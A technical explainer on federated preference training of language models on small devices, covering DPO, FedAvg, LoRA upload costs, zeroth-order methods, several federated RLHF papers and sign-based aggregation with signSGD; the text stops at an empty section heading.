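# Federated RLHF on Resource-Constrained Devices with Sign-Based Aggregation

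## Preference training, federated learning and the limits of a small device

Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback (federated RLHF) trains one AI model on many people's judgments of its outputs while those judgments stay on the phones, robots or other devices where people gave them. It combines two older techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments such as "this answer is better than that one" to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Federated learning trains one model across many devices. Each device works on its own data and sends only the result to a server, which combines the results. Small devices have slow connections, little memory and limited battery power, while a modern language model has billions of weights, so a single upload can take hours. Some methods therefore send only signs, plus or minus, instead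 of full numbers. Par-S²ZPO, an algorithm from April 2026, applies this approach to federated RLHF. Because signs carry less information than full numbers, training may be slower or the model may match people's preferences less well.

### Learning from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a person preferred, and an answer $y_l$ that the same person rejected. For a robot, the pair consists of two attempts at one task. Learning from pairs requires an assumption about how quality leads to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability of a choice to

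$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model also assumes that all users share the same reward function, so it cannot distinguish two users who consistently disagree from one who answers at random. This matters a good deal when the data come from thousands of phones.

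Classical RLHF has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, so that preferred answers score higher. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the model in training, seen as a rule that maps prompts to probabilities of answers) to maximise

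$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,s_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model from the first phase. The log-ratio $s_\theta$ is positive when the policy makes an answer more probable than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Subtracting it penalises drift away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure is demanding for a phone, which would have to run several networks and generate new answers throughout training.

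*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a closed form: $\pi^*(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,s^*(x,y)+c(x)$, where $s^*$ is the log-ratio with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_\theta$ and $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. With the policy in training put in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a margin that a device can compute from the policy and the reference,

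$$m=\beta\,\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the DPO loss is $\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(m)]$. Its gradient, the list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on the loss, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Because the reference stays fixed, only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to this gradient. A step against it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets each pair's weight. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair with margin 3, which the policy already orders correctly, has weight 0.05, while a pair with margin −3 has weight 0.95. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and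 Sarkar, 2026) prints the factor as $\sigma(m)$, which would give the most weight to the pairs that need training least, but its description in words matches the correct sign.

DPO still contains an implicit reward model, as the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, and it works offline, from a fixed set of pairs. This suits a phone, which can store its owner's choices and train on them overnight. The method is still in use. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters (weights), was trained with a form of DPO on 259,922 instances.

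### Training where the data are

Preference data can reveal private information. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar give the examples of a clinician whose rating of a diagnostic answer may contain a patient's health information, and a lawyer whose verdict on a reading of a statute may reflect privileged deliberation. A rating of political commentary reveals a political opinion. They argue that sending such data to a central server may conflict with the European Union's data protection law, which limits collection to what a stated purpose requires, or with HIPAA, the American law on health privacy, though they concede that this depends on consent, de-identification and jurisdiction.

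McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning as the alternative, with a method called FedAvg, short for federated averaging. One round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each device $k$ splits its own $n_k$ examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch, for a set number of passes over its data.
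3. Each device sends its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server.
4. The server computes the weighted average $w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples on all the devices in the average.

Suppose one device holds 300 preference pairs and another holds 100, and each makes five passes over its data in batches of ten. The first takes 150 steps and the second takes 50, but each uploads only once. Their uploads get weights of 3/4 and 1/4 in the average. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments on image classification and language modelling, doing more computation on each device between uploads cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with averaging a gradient after every step.

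Averaging the weights of separately trained models can fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The averaged network performed much worse than either original when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg gives devices the same starting weights every round, but heterogeneous data, meaning data that differ systematically between devices, make the copies diverge again during local training. Preference data are clearly heterogeneous, since one user may want short answers and another long ones.

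Local storage does not guarantee privacy, because an update can contain much of the information in the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Summing many gradients of a dense network makes an attack harder but still possible. DPO updates can also leak the user's choice. The formula above implies that, at zero margin, swapping the preferred and rejected answers exactly reverses the gradient. An observer who knows both answers, such as the company whose model wrote them, could in principle infer the choice from the direction of a single-pair update, and perhaps from the sign of one well-chosen coordinate. A formal limit on leakage requires an additional mechanism such as differential privacy, which POPri and PrivDPO add.

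### Adapters and the price of an upload

FedAvg sends every weight in both directions, which nobody would attempt over a phone connection with a large language model. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, a survey, call full tuning impractical in federated settings for this reason, even though it usually gives better results than partial updates. The standard remedy is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

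$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together contain $r(d+k)$ numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank $r=16$, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original. If the original model is also the reference for DPO, the device can compute the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off, without keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Hu and colleagues found that this method matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on several supervised language tasks, with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights on GPT-3.

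Federated averaging introduces an error with adapters that it doesn't with full weights. The server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and the product of the two averages differs from the average of the products. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, and one device arrives at $A=B=1$ and another at $A=B=-1$. Both devices have the same update, $BA=1$, but the averaged factors are zero, so the combined update is zero. Guo and colleagues describe a method, FLoRA, that stacks the adapters to avoid this error.

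A rank-16 adapter on all seven large matrices of every layer has about 40 million parameters for a model of 7 billion. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical model of this size, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336 and key and value projections of width 1,024. Its adapter would have 41.9 million parameters. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers according to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), and a width of 3,584 and a feed-forward width of 18,944 according to *Reviser* (2026). The same calculation gives 40.4 million. The choice of rank and matrices can change the count severalfold. For Mistral 7B, a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices alone would have 13.6 million parameters, and a rank-64 adapter on all seven matrices would have 168 million.

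The table shows what one device would upload at 16 bits per number over a steady 10 Mbit/s connection. McMahan and colleagues expected 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) or less, so this speed is slightly optimistic.

| Upload | Parameters | Size | Time for one upload | Time for 100 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3 hours 7 minutes | 13 days |
| Adapter | 40 million | 80 MB | 64 seconds | 1 hour 47 minutes |

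A minute per round adds up, because federated fine-tuning usually takes hundreds if not thousands of rounds (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025, *FeedSign*). A device that took part in a thousand rounds would send 80 GB for the adapter alone. Sign compression, as in signSGD with majority vote, cuts each number from 16 bits to one.

The uplink is only one of the scarce resources. The device also has to download new weights every round, so compressing only the uploads does not reduce download traffic. It must also download the 14 GB base model once at the start. Memory limits which models a device can train. Computation takes time and drains the battery, and McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would take part only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. The supply of human judgments is also limited, and better hardware does little to increase it.

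### Why training needs more memory than inference

During inference, the ordinary use of a model, data passes through the layers in one direction, and the device can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once it has that layer's output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, works back from the loss to the first layer and needs the values that the forward pass produced at each layer. The device must therefore store these values, called activations, or recompute them. It must also store the gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, adds two running averages for every trained weight, which alone triple the memory needed to load the model, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). For 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, the weights, gradient and averages take 56 GB, not counting activations.

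With a 40-million-parameter adapter, the trainable part and its gradient and averages shrink to 320 MB. The activations shrink proportionally less, because the trainable parts sit in every layer and the backward pass must still cross most of the network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that full fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B took 12 times the memory of inference. Parameter-efficient tuning, tested with a small trained prefix, still took 6 times the memory of inference.

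Careful engineering can close much of this gap. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) trained LoRA adapters with exact gradients on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, which has 8 GB of memory. Their program stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each, loads them one layer at a time, saves only the activations at layer boundaries and recomputes the rest. Models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters needed between 320 MB and about 1 GB to train on short texts of 256 tokens (word pieces), processed one at a time. Lengthening the texts to 1,024 tokens more than doubled the memory needed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 994 MB. Song and Tang did not test preference training such as DPO, which processes two answers in each step.

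### Estimating a gradient from two trials

Zeroth-order optimization avoids the backward pass altogether. It changes all the weights slightly in a random direction, measures the loss, does the same in the opposite direction, and moves according to the difference. With weights $\theta$, a random perturbation $z$ and a small step $\epsilon$, the two-point estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z.$$

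For a model with two weights $(a,b)$ and the loss $a^2+2b^2$, the loss at $(1,1)$ is 3 and the true gradient is $(2,4)$. With a random draw of $z=(0.5,-1)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the loss is 2.7225 at $(1,1)+\epsilon z$ and 3.3225 at $(1,1)-\epsilon z$, so the fraction equals −3 and the estimate is $(-1.5,\,3)$. The first entry of the estimate has the wrong sign, but moving against the estimate with step size 0.1 still lowers the loss from 3 to 2.30. The same step size with the true gradient would lower it to 1.36. The estimate's errors average out over many random draws.

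Malladi and colleagues made the method practical for language models with a program called MeZO. It stores a short random seed instead of $z$ and regenerates the perturbation when needed, which reduces memory use to the level of inference. Anyone with the same seed can also rebuild a whole training step from one number, so messages can be small regardless of the model's size. In the paper's example, a run of 20,000 steps fits in less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA adapter.

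In theory the slowdown could be severe. With one perturbation per step, the expected squared length of the estimate is $d$ times that of the ordinary gradient, where $d$ is the number of trained weights. The largest safe step is therefore $d$ times smaller, or 40 million times smaller for the adapter. Malladi and colleagues saw a much milder slowdown in their experiments, which they explain by assuming that the loss of a pretrained model curves sharply in only a few directions. On OPT-13B, MeZO came within 1% of full fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 supervised tasks, but it took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for full fine-tuning. It is unclear whether adapters speed up this kind of training. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) attributes lower variance and better convergence to them, whereas Malladi and colleagues saw similar convergence rates with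 and without them.

Song and Tang's comparison is closer to the conditions on a phone and less favourable to zeroth-order training. In server simulations of language modelling, MeZO still performed worse after 100,000 steps than backpropagation did after 1,000. On the iPhone, one backpropagation step took 43% to 94% longer than one MeZO step and used at most about 20% more memory. Multiplying the phone timings by the simulated step counts gives a training time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model of two and a half hours with backpropagation and more than six days with MeZO. *FZOO* (2025) reports needing three times fewer forward passes than MeZO on average, but the improved variants that Song and Tang tried also ended below backpropagation. On a recent phone, then, saving memory is a weak reason on its own to give up gradients, and the small messages that zeroth-order training allows are a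 better one.

Another reason is that the two-point estimate uses only measured outcomes, so it can work where no gradient exists, for example when the outcome is a person's choice. Malladi and colleagues tested this principle by optimizing accuracy directly instead of the usual smooth loss. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the usual loss on one sentiment task (92.7% against 93.3%) and much lower on a question-classification task (68.6% against 94.3%). They named human preferences as a promising use but did not test it.

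Asking people to compare the outputs of freshly perturbed policies would require many human judgments. DPO can reuse the same stored pairs, but this method needs new comparisons at every step, so MeZO's 20,000 steps would require at least 20,000 of them. A thousand users making five judgments a day could supply that many in four days, if one comparison per step were enough to tell which direction was better.

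## FedRLHF and federated DPO, where devices send weight updates

Most methods for federated preference training compute gradients on the device and upload the weight changes at full precision. Sign-based methods have to match the alignment quality of these methods with far smaller uploads. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) was the first published general framework, and it runs the reinforcement learning phase of RLHF on every device.

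### Reinforcement learning on every device

In FedRLHF, device $k$ scores behaviour with its own reward function,

$$R_k=R_k^0+\lambda H_k,$$

where $R_k^0$ is a reward that comes with the task, such as fluency in writing, $H_k$ is a score from the owner's feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. The goal is one policy that maximises $J$, the expected total reward averaged over all $N$ devices. A round has five steps:

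1. The server sends the current weights $\theta_t$ to all devices.
2. Each device runs the policy on its own tasks, for example by writing answers to prompts, and collects feedback on the results.
3. It computes the rewards, estimates the gradient of the expected reward and takes a step of size $\eta$ along it. It then returns to step 2, until it has taken $E$ steps.
4. It uploads the difference between its final weights and $\theta_t$.
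5. The server adds the average of these differences to $\theta_t$.

The feedback and any reward model trained on it stay on the device. Because the policy keeps changing, step 2 needs new feedback throughout training. A local reward model can supply it when the owner does not.

Fan and colleagues proved a convergence bound for the step size $\eta=1/(LE)$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. After $T$ rounds, the average $\bar\theta$ of the server's weights satisfies

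$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*)-J(\bar\theta)\big]\le\frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big)+\frac{G^2+\zeta^2}{2\mu N}+\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best policy, $G$ bounds the length of the gradients, $\zeta^2$ bounds the variance of their noise, and $H_{\max}$ bounds the size of the feedback score. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least $2\mu$ times the gap between the current value of $J$ and its maximum. This means training cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than $\theta^*$. Fan and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

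More rounds shrink only the first term. The last term is an error floor that grows with $\lambda$, even though $J$ already includes the feedback in the reward. Since $L \ge \mu$, the floor is at least $\lambda H_{\max}$, the most that feedback can add to the reward in one step. The theorem therefore guarantees a nearly optimal policy only when human feedback has almost no influence, which makes it a weak foundation for RLHF.

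The middle term falls as more devices join, which is right for random noise but looks too optimistic for the errors of local training. For example, if a policy has a single weight $\theta$, and half of the devices have the objective $-\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and the other half $-\frac18(\theta+1)^2$, the average objective is highest at $\theta=0.6$. With two local steps per round and the theorem's step size, training settles at 0.524 regardless of the number of devices. The first group moves closer to its own optimum in the first local step, so its gradients shrink more by the second step and it has less influence on the result.

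The experiments used simulated feedback. For film recommendation, Fan and colleagues picked ten users from the MovieLens ratings and trained a small network to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A rule-based program supplied the users' feedback by labelling predictions "too high", "too low" or "about right" and choosing between pairs of films. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% in five rounds, averaged over five runs. The rank correlation used to measure the fit to individual tastes ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another.

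The language experiment trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Five simulated review platforms each held about 10,000 IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human raters. Each platform gave the classifier's score a different weight, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the remaining weight to fluency. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and overtook that of centralized training after roughly 1,500 samples. This comparison, which used a single random seed, suggests that averaging updates does not necessarily hurt reinforcement learning on an easy, shared goal, but it does not measure how well the reviews match anyone's preferences.

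### Federated DPO

With DPO, devices do not have to generate and score new answers. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) uses DPO for the local training in FedAvg. In each round, the server picks $S$ of the $N$ devices. Each one takes $E$ gradient descent steps with step size $\eta$ on the average DPO loss, using a new small batch of its stored preference pairs for each step. It then uploads its new weights, or only its LoRA adapter, and the server averages the uploads. All devices use the same frozen reference policy.

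The preference pairs and the reference model never change, so a device can compute the reference probabilities once and store them as two numbers per pair. After that, it needs only the policy model in memory.

Jiang's theorem covers step sizes up to $1/(8LE)$ or $S/(16LNE)$, whichever is smaller:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{2(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta ET}+\frac{8L\eta\zeta^2}{S}+16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2+\frac{16L^2\eta^2E^2\zeta^2}{S}.$$

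The left side is the average squared length of the gradient. A value near zero means that training has settled, but not necessarily on a model that people like. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. $\kappa^2$ bounds the average squared distance between the devices' gradients and the overall gradient, and is zero if all users' data are alike.

**Local steps.** Going from one local step to five cuts the first term to a fifth without any extra upload. It also multiplies the $\kappa^2$ term by five and the last noise term by 25, because each device moves further towards its own optimum before the server averages. The first term shrinks this much only if the step size $\eta$ is well below its limit. At the limit, taking five times as many steps requires a step size five times smaller, so the first term stays the same.

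With partial participation, fewer devices per round make the averages noisier, hence the division by $S$. The step size also has a stricter limit, $S/(16LNE)$ instead of $1/(8LE)$. If 100 of 10,000 phones take part in each round, this limit is 200 times smaller, and the first term shrinks 200 times more slowly. The proof needs only the looser limit, so the stricter one may be unnecessary. On the other hand, the bound has no term for the risk that the chosen users are unrepresentative, although Jiang's own lower bound contains one, of order $E\kappa^2/S$.

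**Differences between devices.** The proof does not establish the theorem's claim that a small enough step size makes the effect of $\kappa^2$ vanish. In the appendix, Jiang first derives a bound with a constant $2\kappa^2$, an error floor that neither more rounds nor smaller steps can lower. Jiang then replaces this constant with $16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$ plus a multiple of the noise to reach the published form, on the grounds that $\eta$ is small. But a smaller $\eta$ shrinks the replacement without changing $2\kappa^2$. Even at the largest permitted step size, $16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$ is at most $\kappa^2/4$.

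The floor is probably too pessimistic. If all devices take part and each takes one local step, their averaged update is an ordinary gradient step on all the pairs together, so differences between users create no floor. With several local steps, the true floor presumably lies between zero and the proven one, but the proof does not show where.

The theorem also assumes that the policy's scores are linear in fixed features, which makes the policy simpler than a neural network. This lets Jiang calculate $L$ and the noise limit explicitly. Both are proportional to the length of the answer or action sequence, so doubling the length halves the permitted step size.

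The tests used DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and five simulated devices with 120 preference pairs each. One set of pairs came from Reddit votes (SHP) and another from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). After 80 rounds on the Reddit data, Jiang's measure of the remaining gradient was lower with more local steps, at about 0.87 with one, 0.096 with three and 0.039 with six. It was also lower with more devices per round, at about 0.56 with one, 0.29 with three and 0.10 with five. On the Anthropic data, five devices did no better than three (0.67 against 0.65).

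These runs used a step size of 0.0001, which is so small that any harm from extra local steps could hardly appear. The centralized baseline came last, but it processed only four pairs per round, compared with 60 for five devices taking three steps each. Results on preference data are rare in this field, but the gradient lengths and training losses reported here give little information about alignment quality.

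### Does the reference drift?

In the vision paper that makes the privacy case for distributed training, Jiang and colleagues describe a failure that ordinary federated learning cannot have. The DPO loss depends on the reference as well as on the policy. If devices $i$ and $j$ use different references, the rewards implied by their losses differ by

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{j}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{i}(y|x)},$$

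even when their policies are identical. They call this reference drift and argue that it can halt training. The policy does not appear in the formula, so the drift is exactly zero when all devices share one frozen reference. That is the standard set-up, and with LoRA the reference is simply the model without its adapter. Drift can arise if a device takes its latest download as the reference, misses an agreed update of the reference, or stores the reference at a different precision.

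Jiang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two devices whose users have opposite preferences between the same two answers. Each device's reference already gives its own user's favourite a higher probability, and the shared policy is neutral. The two updates nearly cancel, so the policy does not move. They state that this would not happen with equal references, but the DPO gradient shows otherwise. If each reference makes its user's favourite $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the other answer, and $\beta=0.1$, both margins are −0.1, both pairs have weight 0.525, and the updates cancel. With one neutral reference for both devices, the weights are 0.5 and the updates also cancel. If the shared reference makes one answer more probable, the policy moves until it matches the reference and then stops. The policy stalls because the users disagree. A common reference cannot resolve that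 disagreement, but a personal adapter for each user could.

The example also shows that the reference affects the weight of a pair's update but never its direction, and that at $\beta=0.1$ even a sizeable difference between references barely changes the weight.

The proposed remedy is a synchronized reset, in which the server makes the current policy the new reference for all devices every few rounds. This needs no extra download, but each device must keep a second adapter and recompute its reference probabilities. Resets also change the goal of training, because DPO then holds the policy near its version at the last reset instead of near the original model. Over many resets, the policy can move much further from the original.

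Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-million-parameter network with 120 preference pairs and five simulated devices. After 50 rounds, centralized DPO reached a loss of about 0.42. Federated DPO reached about 0.62 with a reset every four rounds and stayed at 0.68 to 0.70 without resets. Every DPO run starts at zero margin, where the loss $-\log\sigma(0)$ is 0.693, so the run without resets had learned almost nothing. The description of that run gives no reason why the reference models would have differed. If the devices all used the same frozen reference model, something other than drift caused the failure.

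The losses may not be comparable either. A reset replaces the reference with the current policy, which returns every margin to zero and the loss to 0.693 without changing the model. A policy with a margin of 0.15 on every pair has a loss of 0.62 just before a reset and 0.693 just after. The losses would be comparable if they all used the original reference, but Jiang and colleagues do not specify which reference they used. Their win rate is a fairer measure because it always uses the initial model as its reference. It is the share of held-out pairs for which training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The centralized model reached about 67%, and the federated models scored lower. In tests with added privacy noise, resets generally gave equal or higher win rates, but with 60 held-out pairs, a single pair changes the win rate by 1.7 points.

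Other runs weaken the case for resets. When the devices exchanged weights with their neighbours instead of using a server, frozen references gave a loss of 0.55, the lowest of all the distributed runs. Periodic resets to the neighbours' average raised it back to between 0.68 and 0.70. In Jiang's DistilGPT-2 tests, federated DPO with a frozen reference lowered the loss steadily. Jiang and colleagues present their small test only as a demonstration. Their network started without pretrained weights, and training changed just 4,096 adapter parameters. For now, giving every device the same frozen reference is the sensible precaution.

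### Weighting devices by their progress

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable. GRPO needs no value network, the extra model that some other reinforcement learning methods use to predict rewards, but the device has to generate several answers for every prompt.

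The division causes problems in a federation. Two answers with rewards 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and 1, and so do two answers with rewards 0.50 and 0.51, so a trivial improvement on one device can produce as large an update as a major one on another. To address this, *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has each device upload its recent average reward along with its adapter. The server keeps a running average of each device's past rewards and computes a relative gain $h_i$, which is the latest reward minus that average, divided by the usual size of the device's fluctuations. Device $i$ then gets a weight proportional to $e^{h_i/\tau}$. At $\tau=1.5$, the lowest value in the main experiments, a device with a gain of 1 counts about twice as much as a device with no gain.

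The convergence bound gives no support for this weighting. Its error floor is proportional to

$$e^{2h_{\max}/\tau_{\min}}\Big(\kappa^2+\frac{\zeta^2}{E}\Big),$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest possible gain and $\tau_{\min}$ the lowest $\tau$. Equal weights make the exponential factor 1. With gains of up to 2 and $\tau_{\min}=1.5$ it is 14. The bound describes the worst case, so the weighting may still help in practice, but the argument for it has to come from experiments.

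Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language models of 3 to 11 billion parameters with five devices, on mathematical reasoning (Open-R1) and geometry problems (GEOQA). Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.7% of the Open-R1 test questions correctly when trained with FGRPO and 45.8% when trained with FedAvg. On GEOQA, the scores were 51.4% and 48.9%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, FGRPO scored 41.9% on Open-R1, the same method with weights based on data volume scored 40.7%, and FedAvg scored 38.6%. More than half of the improvement over FedAvg therefore came from something other than the new weights, probably the Adam-style server update.

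The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so these results apply to checkable tasks, not to preferences. With human ratings, the scheme would have the questionable effect of shifting influence over the shared model from steadily dissatisfied users to those whose ratings had just gone up. The server also has to trust the rewards that devices report.

### Learning from a user's reactions

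SPEAR, from Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, is designed for feedback that arrives during ordinary use. The user indicates whether an answer is satisfactory and, if it is not, gives a hint. The model tries again with the hint, at most twice in the main experiments. The device then sorts the results:

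- A satisfactory answer goes into the "win" set. If it took a hint to get there, the device pairs the answer with the original prompt, so that the model learns to manage without the hint.
- An unsatisfactory first answer goes into the "lose" set. It has weight 1 if a later attempt succeeded and 0.5 if none did, because in the latter case the device has no better answer to compare it with.

SPEAR raises the probability of winning answers through ordinary supervised training. In losing answers, it adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ on a token to which the model gives probability $p$, which is 2.3 when $p = 0.9$. The penalty applies only if $p$ exceeds a threshold and the token is near the end of the answer, where Lee and colleagues found that errors concentrate. SPEAR suits small devices because it needs no reference policy or groups of answers.

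Lee and colleagues simulated 50 devices and trained LoRA adapters on four sets of questions. With Llama 3.2 3B, SPEAR's average accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 62.7% for supervised training on the winning answers alone and 57.8% for GRPO, which had to use small groups because memory was limited. Much of SPEAR's lead over supervised training comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which SPEAR scored 65.8% and supervised training scored 49.5%, no better than guessing. Without that set, the lead falls from 7.0 to 3.8 points.

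No live users took part. The simulated user was satisfied when the answer was correct, and its hints came from the solutions, such as the first two or three words of the right answer or the opening lines of a worked solution. Real users would often be less consistent and less helpful. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant hints could leave a device with no winning answers.

The aggregation rule makes this worse because the server weights each device by its number of winning answers. If one user is satisfied with 90 of 100 answers and another with 10, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the model learns least from the users it satisfies least often. A device with no satisfactory answers has no influence, however many bad answers it has recorded.

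### The size of the uploads

When devices train an adapter, all of these methods upload one number for each adapter parameter. For a model of 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report 308 MB per device per round at LoRA rank 32. This matches a direct count. A rank-32 adapter on all seven large matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5 7B has 80.7 million parameters, which take 323 million bytes at 32 bits each, or 308 MB if a megabyte is 2^20 bytes.

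Jiang and colleagues give a higher figure, 168 million parameters or about 670 MB, for a smaller adapter of rank 16. This may be a count of bytes mistaken for parameters, because Mistral 7B's rank-16 adapter has 41.9 million parameters, which take 168 million bytes at 32 bits each. The table gives upload times over a 10 Mbit/s connection, where a rank-16 adapter stored at 16 bits per parameter takes about a minute.

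| Upload for a 7-billion-parameter model | Parameters | Bits each | Size | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, as in FGRPO | 80.7 million | 32 | 323 MB | 4 minutes 18 seconds |
| Figure from Jiang and colleagues | 168 million | 32 | 672 MB | 8 minutes 58 seconds |
| Rank-32 adapter, signs only | 80.7 million | 1 | 10 MB | 8 seconds |

Jiang's tests ran for 80 rounds. A device that took part in every round would upload 26 GB for the rank-32 adapter at full precision, which would take 5 hours and 45 minutes. Sending only the signs would reduce this to about 800 MB and 11 minutes.

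## signSGD with majority vote, which sends one bit per parameter

The basic method for sending only signs is signSGD with majority vote, which Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *signSGD* for training across many machines. One round has four steps:

1. Each device computes the gradient of its own loss at the current weights.
2. For every weight, it sends one bit: plus if the gradient entry is positive, minus if it is negative.
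3. The server counts the bits for each weight and returns the sign that most devices sent.
4. Every device moves each weight by a fixed step $\eta$ against that sign.

With $S$ devices and gradients $g_1,\dots,g_S$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{S}\text{sign}(g_k)\Big).$$

Every weight moves the same distance in every round, whether its gradient is steep or nearly flat.

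For the 40-million-parameter adapter, one upload is 5 MB and takes 4 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. Signs for all 7 billion weights of the full model take up 875 MB, which takes 11 minutes and 40 seconds to upload. These uploads are 32 times smaller than they would be with 32-bit numbers, the usual comparison, and 16 times smaller than with 16-bit numbers. FeedSign, from Cai and colleagues, reduces the upload much further by taking a single vote per training step, on a shared perturbation.

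The server also sends back one bit per weight, so downlink traffic shrinks as much as uplink traffic, but only for devices that already have the current weights. A phone that missed some rounds must download either every missed vote, at 5 MB each, or the whole 80 MB adapter, which is the smaller download after more than 16 missed rounds. If phones take part once in a hundred rounds, most of the downlink saving disappears.

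Devices vote after every gradient, so they lose the 10- to 100-fold reduction in rounds that FedAvg gets from local steps. A 16-fold saving per upload may therefore not reduce total traffic at all. But all devices compute their gradients at the same weights, which avoids the error from averaging LoRA factors separately. Plain signSGD also doesn't store Adam's running averages, which saves 160 MB of memory for the adapter, though the device still has to run backpropagation.

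### What the convergence theorem assumes

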